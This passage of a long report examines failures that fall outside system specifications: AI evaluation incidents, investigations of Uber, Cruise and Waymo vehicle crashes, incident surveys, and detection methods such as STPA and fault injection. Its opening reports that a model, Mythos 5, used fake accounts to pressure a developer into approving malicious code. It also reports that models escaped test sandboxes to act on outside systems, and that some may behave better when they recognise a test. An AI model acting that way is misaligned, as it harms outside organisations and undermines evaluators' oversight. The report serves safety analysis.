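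The same uncertainty affects another case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security test. The model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised they were being tested.

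There is some evidence that training contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not succeed. It released the other version, which staff found more usable, and now says that leaving out those tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, two versions started from the same point midway through training. The one with more of this training averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. But Anthropic found no single root cause. It suggests that models may also conclude too readily that they are in a simulation because so many of their training tasks are simulations.

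### A shared fault and different behaviour

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement was to measure a model's ability to attack without harming outsiders, and the domain assumption was that the model could reach only the simulated network. When this was false, a channel opened that neither company had allowed for. What the model did then determined whether anyone came to harm:

chance of harm = chance of reaching real systems × chance of a harmful action once there

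Isolation reduces the probability that a model reaches the internet, and training mainly reduces the probability that it then interferes with other organisations. The six runs reported in July were about one in 23,500 of those reviewed, a rate that reflects both probabilities. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* similarly puts the rate below one in 10,000 advanced simulations and says that incidents usually occurred after hundreds of turns. Neither account gives the number of models that reached the internet but left other organisations alone, so the second probability cannot be calculated from the incidents. The 82% measured in the replication is compatible with these low rates because Anthropic designed the replication to create conditions that were rare in the original tests.

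The open connection affected several companies. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that OpenAI and Meta also disclosed attacks on outside systems by their models during Irregular's tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the four Anthropic cases as a problem in the supply of evaluations rather than four independent model failures. This explains well how the models reached real systems, but not why they responded so differently to signs that the systems were real.

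Irregular says that the issue came from one evaluation scenario and that later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. But Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular's post focuses on the fictional company that shared a name with a real website, and blames human oversight. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared root cause does not make several events a single incident. He also objected that outside readers could not test anything in the post.

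METR does not appear to have published independent findings on these incidents by early December 2026. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate METR review, drew only on Anthropic's own August report. In another METR review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least check that case.

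Sealing every test more tightly would have prevented these incidents. But according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. The institute's test of Mythos 5 shows that a deliberate connection can also lead to unauthorised actions, so tests with internet access still need limits on what the model may do.

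Anthropic now asks its partners to check the isolation before each evaluation, confirm that the exercise can be solved, and use a monitor that can stop a run. It also asks them to replace claims such as "You do not have internet access" with instructions such as "You should not access the internet". The old wording presented a domain assumption as a fact, and the models used it to interpret what they found. An instruction remains valid even if someone has left the connection open. An instruction may not be enough in runs that last 10 to 34 hours, given how quickly the reminders to Mythos 5 lost their effect. But Anthropic added those reminders after the model had chosen its course, and a limit stated at the start might keep it from choosing that course.

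## Accident investigations of automated vehicles

After a serious road accident, outside investigators can often obtain sensor logs, internal messages and interviews that a company would not publish voluntarily. Three cases involving automated vehicles produced such records, though the investigators were not equally independent. A federal agency examined a fatal Uber crash in 2018. A law firm working for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, examined a Cruise accident in 2023, and a state regulator questioned Waymo after a power cut in 2025. None of the investigators traced the harm to a broken component.

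### Uber, Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The modified Volvo was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that looks for causes and does not assign blame, obtained the car's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go.

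| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
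| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car was still roughly 110 metres away, several times its stopping distance, when the radar first detected her. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her tracking history, including the evidence that she was moving across the road. It then predicted her path from a goal typical of the new class, assuming that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was.

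Uber's designers had made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so the software assigned them no goal. It could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman the car struck as one. Adding such crossings to the specification would therefore not have been enough unless Uber also changed how the software handled objects whose classification was uncertain.

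At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a need to brake harder than 7 m/s² or to increase braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had introduced this pause because false alarms could cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software was designed to brake as hard as Uber allowed, but only if doing so could prevent the collision. It could not, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Removing the pause alone would have helped only a little, because braking that increases at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

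Volvo's emergency braking system was off. Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's driving system, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The brake unit also had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In a simulation Volvo ran for the investigators, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

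The operator had looked down towards the centre console 23 times in nearly three minutes. The last glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by a personal phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to counter automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

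Two domain assumptions had failed: that pedestrians cross at crosswalks, and that the operator would be watching when the software made a mistake. Better specification could have addressed much of the first failure. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed and to brake to reduce the severity of a collision. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving. As for the second failure, written rules already required operators to monitor the road and keep their hands near the wheel, but Uber needed to make sure that they did.

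The crash also happened within Uber's operating conditions. The software could start only on mapped routes, and Uber allowed speeds up to 45 mph on ordinary roads, by day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. These limits barely cover how other people will behave.

### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped briefly, and then dragged her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, with many of Exponent's technical details blacked out.

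The taxi probably could not have avoided hitting her. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and Exponent calculated that the taxi would have had to start braking by then to avoid contact. It started braking half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too, but it counted the software's failure to predict that she might enter the lane as a contributing factor.

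The software's response to a collision depended partly on where on the car the impact occurred. Just before this collision, the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software wrongly located her at the side of the car, recorded a side impact and began to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where such a manoeuvre should end, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. The software therefore rejected the position and drove on, reaching 7.7 mph.

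The taxi eventually stopped because her body was resisting its movement and the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the other wheels. The software reacted to the mismatch by stopping the taxi immediately, as it would for a malfunction. The taxi came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting her.

Pulling over after a side impact makes sense because it gets the car out of traffic, but the design assumed that nobody could be underneath the car. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, records that Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November for a defect in how the software behaved after collisions. The two findings are compatible if "fault" means a departure from the design and "defect" includes an unsafe design. The mislabelled map was an ordinary data error.

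Better specification would probably have prevented the dragging, though not the first impact. The software already treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person when it chose a response. A rule to stay still after any contact with such an object until someone had checked would not have required the software to locate the pedestrian correctly. Exponent observed that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

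By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise meant to disclose it by showing officials the full video and waiting for questions. In three meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

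Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not those at General Motors, which was also the law firm's client. Exponent also relied on data from Cruise. Its account of the impact is detailed and unflattering, but outsiders cannot check the passages it is based on.

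### Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025

A rule that keeps a car stopped until a person has checked can cause problems when many cars follow it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

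Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo, citing trade secrets, declined at a January hearing to say how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) told the Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted, under the commission's definition, as needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car later drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 would not give a failure rate for dark signals.

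Requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. At 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the electrical substation that had caused the power cut had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. A stalled Waymo car later delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

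Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The hotline, which the city needed to get the cars moved, was therefore overloaded too. SFMTA warns that its count is incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency, and that it cannot always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

An invented example shows how a sensible rule for one car can fail across a fleet. Suppose that a company has 800 cars, that each moving car has a 1% chance of asking for help in any minute, and that the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, about eight arrive each minute and the staff rarely fall behind. A power cut then raises the chance to 5% for every car at once:

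800 × 0.05 = 40 requests a minute

The staff can answer only half of these requests. About 160 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, even though waiting cars make no new requests. Every car has followed its instructions. The real situation can be worse, because a waiting car may block others. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were blocking one another, and clearing them may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote staff treat each car as independent.

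The domain assumption was that requests would arrive slowly enough for people to answer them promptly. A better specification for a single car could not have guaranteed this, but one for the whole fleet could have done more, for example by setting a maximum wait for when a tenth of the cars request help at once. Engineers could test such a requirement in simulation before a real emergency. To meet it, Waymo would still need enough staff, or cars that need less help.

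Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark areas with power cuts so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes address the cause of the December backlog. An earthquake or a mobile network failure could overload the remote staff for a different reason, so SFMTA asked for emergency plans that scale with the size of the fleet and for joint exercises to test them.

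### Regulation and restrictions in 2026

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026, and their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations*. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that the department had published a first draft in April 2025, so the rules were not simply a response to the power cut. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes two rules directly relevant to that night's events. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local officials can electronically order cars out of an emergency area.

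Cars must leave such an area within two minutes, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The rule turns an expectation about the fleet into a testable requirement. But a car waiting for an overloaded remote worker may be unable to comply, so the fleet still needs spare capacity. Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer then has 72 hours to respond, as Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) reports.

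In July, San Francisco's mayor called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In October, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported a new rule that penalises companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes.

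Regulators can also narrow a system's operating conditions. In November, the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard". *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026) reports that, according to the company, the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had been using them in five of its 13 operating areas. The restriction removes the hazard from the freeways without requiring anyone to know exactly which assumption failed, but it makes the service less useful.

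### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the car industry's standard for dangers of this kind. Unlike the older ISO 26262 series, which deals with malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics, it does not assume that the intended behaviour is safe. It covers unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which include gaps in the specification and limits on how well a working component performs. These insufficiencies become hazardous when the vehicle meets a triggering condition, such as a situation that its sensors cannot interpret correctly.

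Under the standard, Uber's failure to provide for people crossing away from a crosswalk was a gap in the specification, and the pedestrian was the triggering condition. Cruise's misjudgment of the impact was a performance limitation. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver's inattention, and maps that can affect safety. It leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards, so it probably excludes deliberate attacks on traffic signs.

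Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests fits the ISO standard less well. The standard covers remote assistance when it can affect a vehicle's decisions and create a hazard, so the requests are in scope. But it defines gaps in the intended behaviour at the level of the vehicle. An engineer could examine one car's request and find that waiting is safe, without considering what happens when hundreds of cars make the same request. An engineer who analysed the whole control arrangement, for example with STPA, would be more likely to consider this.

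The standard has separate clauses for known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and it calls for monitoring after a vehicle goes on sale. It suggests long-term road testing as one way to find problems, but even extensive testing can miss rare combinations of conditions. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. A failure that occurs on average once in 100,000 trips has about a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 50,000. ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

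### The driving behind the three cases

Like operators' postmortems, accident investigations cannot show how common a failure is. The NTSB counted 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the Uber car. According to Cruise, the October 2023 accident was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles.

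One injury in five million miles is too little data to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If such injuries occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. The first rate would be worrying for a large taxi service, and the second would be excellent.

By December 2025, Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, and Fortune (2025) reported that its cars were on course to complete more than 14 million rides that year. The company says it has improved road safety. Miles and rides measure only exposure, so judging that claim also requires a count of crashes at each level of severity and a comparison with human drivers on similar roads. Even 100 million miles gives little evidence about the rarest accidents. A fleet that caused a certain kind of crash once per 100 million miles on average would have a 37%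 chance of driving that far without one.

Miles driven are also a poor measure of how much evidence there is about failures that affect a whole fleet. The 829 cars in the power cut stopped for the same reason and relied on the same group of remote staff, so their stops were not 829 independent trials. The amount of evidence about the next such emergency depends mainly on how many emergencies the fleet has been through, and little on ordinary driving.

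## Surveys and incident collections

Nobody has published a rate at which deployed AI systems fail in ways that lie outside their formal specification. Calculating one requires a count of failures and a count of the occasions when one could have occurred, such as requests answered or miles driven. Surveys and incident collections mostly give the percentage of recorded problems that fall into each category. Those percentages depend on whom the researchers asked, what they counted as a problem and how they defined the categories.

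### What practitioners report

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people who work on such systems. They recruited 63 through social media, mostly by direct message on LinkedIn, and 28 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. About half the respondents had three years' experience or less. The share in Pakistan, Australia or the United States is 78% in the results section but 85% in a later passage.

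Seventy per cent said they had met problems in deployed systems. The researchers asked these people to describe the problems and their causes, and sorted the answers into seven themes. Of the problems they described, 38% concerned model performance, 25% response time, 14% infrastructure, 11% security and privacy, and 8% fairness. The rest concerned consistency and accessibility.

The themes also do not reliably identify failures that involve unspecified channels. The infrastructure theme includes ordinary overload, such as a recommendation engine that crashes during the Black Friday sales. But when one participant found that a language model became much slower while sharing a server with another running model, this interaction with infrastructure was classified under response time.

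About three-quarters of the participants who monitor their systems had encountered problems, compared with a little under half of those who do not. This may be because monitoring reveals problems, or because people start monitoring after they have problems. If monitoring does reveal problems, surveys will miss many failures, because an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, cited by Naveed and colleagues, found that most models in use had no monitoring.

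### Incidents at Microsoft

Two studies used Microsoft's internal incident records, which are more detailed than survey answers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covered June 2020 to February 2024. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents, but took their figures on causes from a smaller set of severe incidents that had a detailed root-cause analysis. They could not disclose the size of that set under company policy. Two researchers labelled the incidents independently, over several rounds, and kept the round in which they agreed most. Their agreement score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, therefore probably overstates how clear the categories are.

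*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines all 156 high-severity incidents on a Microsoft platform between April and June 2025. Five engineers labelled about 31 incidents each. If an incident had several causes, they chose the one that appeared first in its written summary.

| Chen and colleagues | Share | Ranganathan and colleagues | Share |
|---|---:|---|---:|
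| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Inference engine (the program that runs the model) | 60% |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Infrastructure | 20% |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | Model configuration | 16% |
| Customers' incorrect use | 14.1% | Operational failures | 4% |
| Operators' errors | 12.7% | | |

The infrastructure figures, 27.2% in the earlier study and 20% in the later one, are not directly comparable because the studies define the category differently. About a quarter of Ranganathan and colleagues' infrastructure category is misconfigured deployment templates, which would fit more naturally under configuration issues in Chen and colleagues' classification. The 60% for the inference engine consists mostly of timeouts and exhausted resources, for which the earlier study has no separate category.

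Neither set of causes isolates unspecified channels. Chen and colleagues' infrastructure category includes faulty graphics cards that produced gibberish, which would qualify, but also network failures that only made a service unavailable. Their figures on symptoms come closer but are still too broad. In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the service returned an invalid result without an error, but these incidents include faulty content filters and cases where the model failed to understand the prompt.

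The later study has a more basic limit because its breakdown assigns an HTTP error code, the number a server returns when a request fails, to all 156 incidents. A server that returns a fluent but worse answer reports success, as Anthropic's presumably did for most of the degraded answers in August 2025. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that serves language models, calls such failures silent. It calls failures that trigger ordinary alarms loud, and nearly all of the 156 incidents were loud by that definition.

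*Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 929 bugs in five inference engines. Over 35% of the bugs caused something other than a crash, such as a wrong output or a hang. That figure is not the share of silent failures, because it includes hangs, which users notice quickly. A bug count also doesn't measure how many requests each bug affected.

### Public outage records

Outsiders have to rely on the status pages where companies announce problems. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected every report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published up to August 2024. Of the 537 reports they analysed, only 33 (6.15%) included a postmortem. They argue that companies can hardly hide the most visible failures, because users complain about them in public. This is reasonable for outages,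 but not for wrong answers that users believe, because users don't know there is anything to complain about.

Wenbin Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a much larger registry to study how AI outages affect automated trading. It combines status pages, postmortems, news and forum reports from January 2025 to October 2026, and reduces 8,189 reports to 5,868 incidents at 30 providers. Of these incidents, 709 were disruptions lasting one to 24 hours that affected software developers who use AI companies' models. Where a company stated the cause, it was a cloud supplier in 27% of cases, a deployment or configuration change in 20%, too much demand in 19%, a software bug in 15% and network routing in 14%.

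However, 95% of the companies' status reports give no cause. If the same is true of the 709 disruptions, the percentages are based on only about 35 of them. Sampling error alone would then mean that the true figure for cloud suppliers could be anywhere from about 15% to 43%. The few stated causes may also be unrepresentative, because a company may be more willing to report a supplier's fault than its own.

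The number of incidents per company is also a poor measure of reliability. Wenbin Wu's registry lists 727 incidents for Anthropic, 97 for Google's AI services and two for Meta's. The differences partly reflect how many people use each service and how readily each company posts a notice. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, opened 35 hourly tickets for one outage, and these had to be merged in the registry.

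### Harms that reach the press and the courts

The AI Incident Database collects publicly reported harms from all kinds of AI, including the deletion of PocketOS's data. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports that it contains over 600 incidents, though that figure may be out of date. The total grows as more people use AI and as journalists and contributors pay more attention to it, so a rising count doesn't by itself mean that systems are failing more often.

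Bajaj assembled a separate collection to find out how many failures are silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The paper's abstract describes 50 real-world incidents, but 14 are synthetic composites, including all six in the "operational" category. Of the 36 real incidents, 19 (53%) were silent. Five of those 19 are evaluation failures, which are silent by Bajaj's definition. Excluding that category, 14 of 31 (45%) were silent.

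The collection has more serious weaknesses than the arithmetic. Bajaj chose and labelled the incidents alone. A second person, whose own research the paper cites, labelled 20 of them and agreed with Bajaj every time, but only labelled the type of failure, not whether it was silent. A program that sorts the incidents by keyword matched Bajaj's labels for 49 of the 50, but Bajaj had developed its rules on those same incidents. One source is the inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon system, which was conventional accounting software, not AI. Four references are dated 2025 but have identifiers from June or July 2026, so the account of related research needs checking too. The collection shows that silent failures can lead to serious harm, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many failures are silent.

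### Where an unspecified channel would be filed

Even an unbiased collection could not show what share of failures involve unspecified channels unless its categories separated them from other causes. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) contains the best-known older list of problems. The list includes entanglement (a change to one input alters the effect of the others), hidden feedback loops, unstable data dependencies, and undeclared consumers, which are programs that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. Several of these are unspecified channels, though the paper does not use that term. The stray brightness setting in the hospital example would be an unstable data dependency, and a bank whose predictions change its customers' behaviour has a feedback loop. The leak of diagnoses through message sizes does not clearly fit any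 category in the list.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, observe that many harmful AI products do not work. They divide failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and misleading claims. A failure through an unspecified channel fits most naturally under "unanticipated interactions", a type of failure after deployment. But someone who thinks the designers should have foreseen the problem, as the hospital's engineers might have with the brightness setting, would call it an engineering failure.

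*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wei Wu, 2026) sorts 22 silent incidents by how they escaped notice. The incidents occurred over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. Two of the five classes, quirks of the environment (one main incident) and mismatched design assumptions (four), are close to false or missing domain assumptions. In one of the four, a program looked for a file in three places, but the live system kept it elsewhere, so the program silently stopped filtering for five days. The tests all passed because the test files were based on the same wrong assumption.

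Five in 22 understates the share of incidents that involved an unspecified channel, even in this one system. In an incident not counted among the five, a logging fault put an error page into the text that a language model was summarising, and the model sent the owner an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened. The error page was an unintended input, but Wei Wu classifies the incident as fabrication because of what the model did with it. The owner and an AI assistant assigned the classes, and nobody checked them independently.

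Bajaj objects that Sculley and colleagues wrote before large language models and so leave out prompt injection, document retrieval and the servers that run the models. The objection is correct, but Bajaj supports it with a table that scores earlier work against the paper's own categories, giving Sculley and colleagues 1.5 out of 8 and Bajaj's paper 8. The table omits Raji and colleagues. Bajaj's six categories follow the layers of a system, so they too split up failures that involve unspecified channels: a supplier's unannounced update counts as model drift, prompt injection as an integration failure and leaked personal data as a compliance failure. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists fifteen failure modes, including "version drift", which would cover only some of these cases.

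Counting unspecified channels would require knowing, for every incident, whether the cause reached the system by a route listed in its specification. None of these collections records this, and for many products nobody could determine it because no written specification exists.

### How failures drop out of the record

A failure enters a collection only if someone notices it and then reports it:

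recorded failures = actual failures × chance of notice × chance of a report

Suppose a service has 100 outages and 100 degradations, or periods of slightly worse answers. If 90% of the outages and 5% of the degradations are recorded, the record will contain 90 outages and five degradations, so degradations will make up about 5% of the record even though they are half of the failures. To correct for this, researchers would need to know how likely each kind of failure is to be recorded, and nobody has measured that.

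News reports and court cases over-represent harm that people can see and blame on someone. Bajaj rates 81% of the 36 real incidents as critical or high in severity, which reflects what reaches a court or a newspaper. Operators' records over-represent outages, because these set off alarms and customers demand an explanation. *FailureAtlas* argues that silent failures are missing from such records because most companies have no way to detect them, not because they are rare. The point about detection is convincing, but the claim that silent failures are not rare is harder to support, since the catalogue contains only two. The incidents in Wei Wu's study stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days, and the study could not include any that were still hidden when it ended.

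Researchers also assign categories after someone has explained the failure. Chen and colleagues required a detailed root-cause analysis, which excludes severe incidents that nobody could explain. Faults with an unexpected route are probably common among those. An explanation can also change. Anthropic's engineers worked around their disappearing-token fault for eight months before they traced it to number formats and the compiler. Researchers assembling a collection during those months would have had little reason to file the fault under either.

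### Comparisons that the numbers allow

Chen and colleagues compared incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services with an equal number from its other cloud services, using the same database and period. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. The generative-AI incidents also took about 70% longer to resolve on average. Because all the records came from one company, differences in record-keeping between companies cannot explain these results. But 45.9% of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview, so both differences may reflect new products as much as anything particular to AI.

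In the 2025 study, engine failures caused about three times as many severe incidents as infrastructure failures, by its engineers' definitions. The survey's 14% cannot be meaningfully compared or averaged with Microsoft's 20% and 27.2%, because the survey covers problems that people remembered, while the Microsoft figures cover severe incidents, each under a different definition of infrastructure.

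## How these failures are detected

Every detection method requires some knowledge in advance. A hazard analyst needs a description of how the system is controlled, and an engineer who injects faults needs a list of faults to inject. Someone who compares two platforms doesn't need a list, but must decide how much difference to accept. After release, a monitor tracks only what somebody has chosen to measure, and users report only problems they can recognise.

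### Hazard analysis

In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed an accident theory called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as a property of a whole system and an accident as a failure of control. An accident can happen because a part breaks, or because the parts interact badly even though each works as designed. Leveson and John Thomas used this theory to develop System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards before they cause harm.

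*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes the four steps of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the system states (hazards) that could lead to them. Next, they draw a diagram showing who or what controls each process, the commands sent and the feedback returned. They then ask when each command would be unsafe. Finally, they look for circumstances that could produce the unsafe command, such as missing feedback.

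A controller can act unsafely in four ways: it can fail to give a needed command, give a wrong one, give one at the wrong time, or apply one for too long or too short a time. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that timing and duration errors may be especially hard to handle with AI, which can act much faster than the people supervising it.

In the Waymo power-cut case, the controller was a remote worker and the command was permission to cross a junction whose traffic lights were out. An analyst who asked what could make that permission arrive too late might well have thought of hundreds of cars requesting it at once. But this is easier to see in hindsight, and only an analyst who had included the remote staff in the diagram would have asked the question.

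Google's engineers describe a similar failure in an article published by USENIX, a computing association. One of Google's programs reduces the computing quota of internal services that don't use all of it. In 2021 it received a figure that greatly understated a critical service's usage, and calculated a quota below what the service needed. Google delayed such cuts for several weeks so that someone could object, but the system sent no notice of the pending cut. The cut caused a significant outage. The program had responded as designed to false feedback. The engineers say that feedback is often less well understood than commands, and that STPA has since helped them anticipate similar problems. Each analysis took weeks of engineers' time. The analyses found hundreds of scenarios in total, but the engineers do not estimate how many hazards were missed.

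Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems: a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns to dose insulin, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The main steps worked for all three but needed adapting, partly because the models are opaque. Their evidence is their own experience of using the method, so it shows that STPA is usable on AI systems but not what share of hazards it finds. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) points out that the number of items to analyse in STPA can grow exponentially.

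### Fault injection

Many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains. Engineers therefore cause them deliberately and observe the effects.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, placed a program between AI agents and their software tools. The program could return an error or a wrong result, delay an answer, or never answer. They classified 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public software projects to get a realistic mix of faults, then ran 25 tasks with two models and three kinds of agent software. A third of the 1,350 runs included faults.

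The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 with faults, but the agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs, depending on the configuration. A monitor that counted finished runs would have missed most of the damage. The larger model tolerated faults no better than the smaller one, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

The mix of faults is biased toward those that persist and that others can reproduce, because it is based on reports and people mostly report such faults. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred were temporary or intermittent, so the experiment provides little evidence about intermittent faults like the one in Anthropic's compiler. In 12% of the runs meant to contain faults, none occurred, sometimes because the agent never used a tool. For example, one agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 for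 fulfilling the task.

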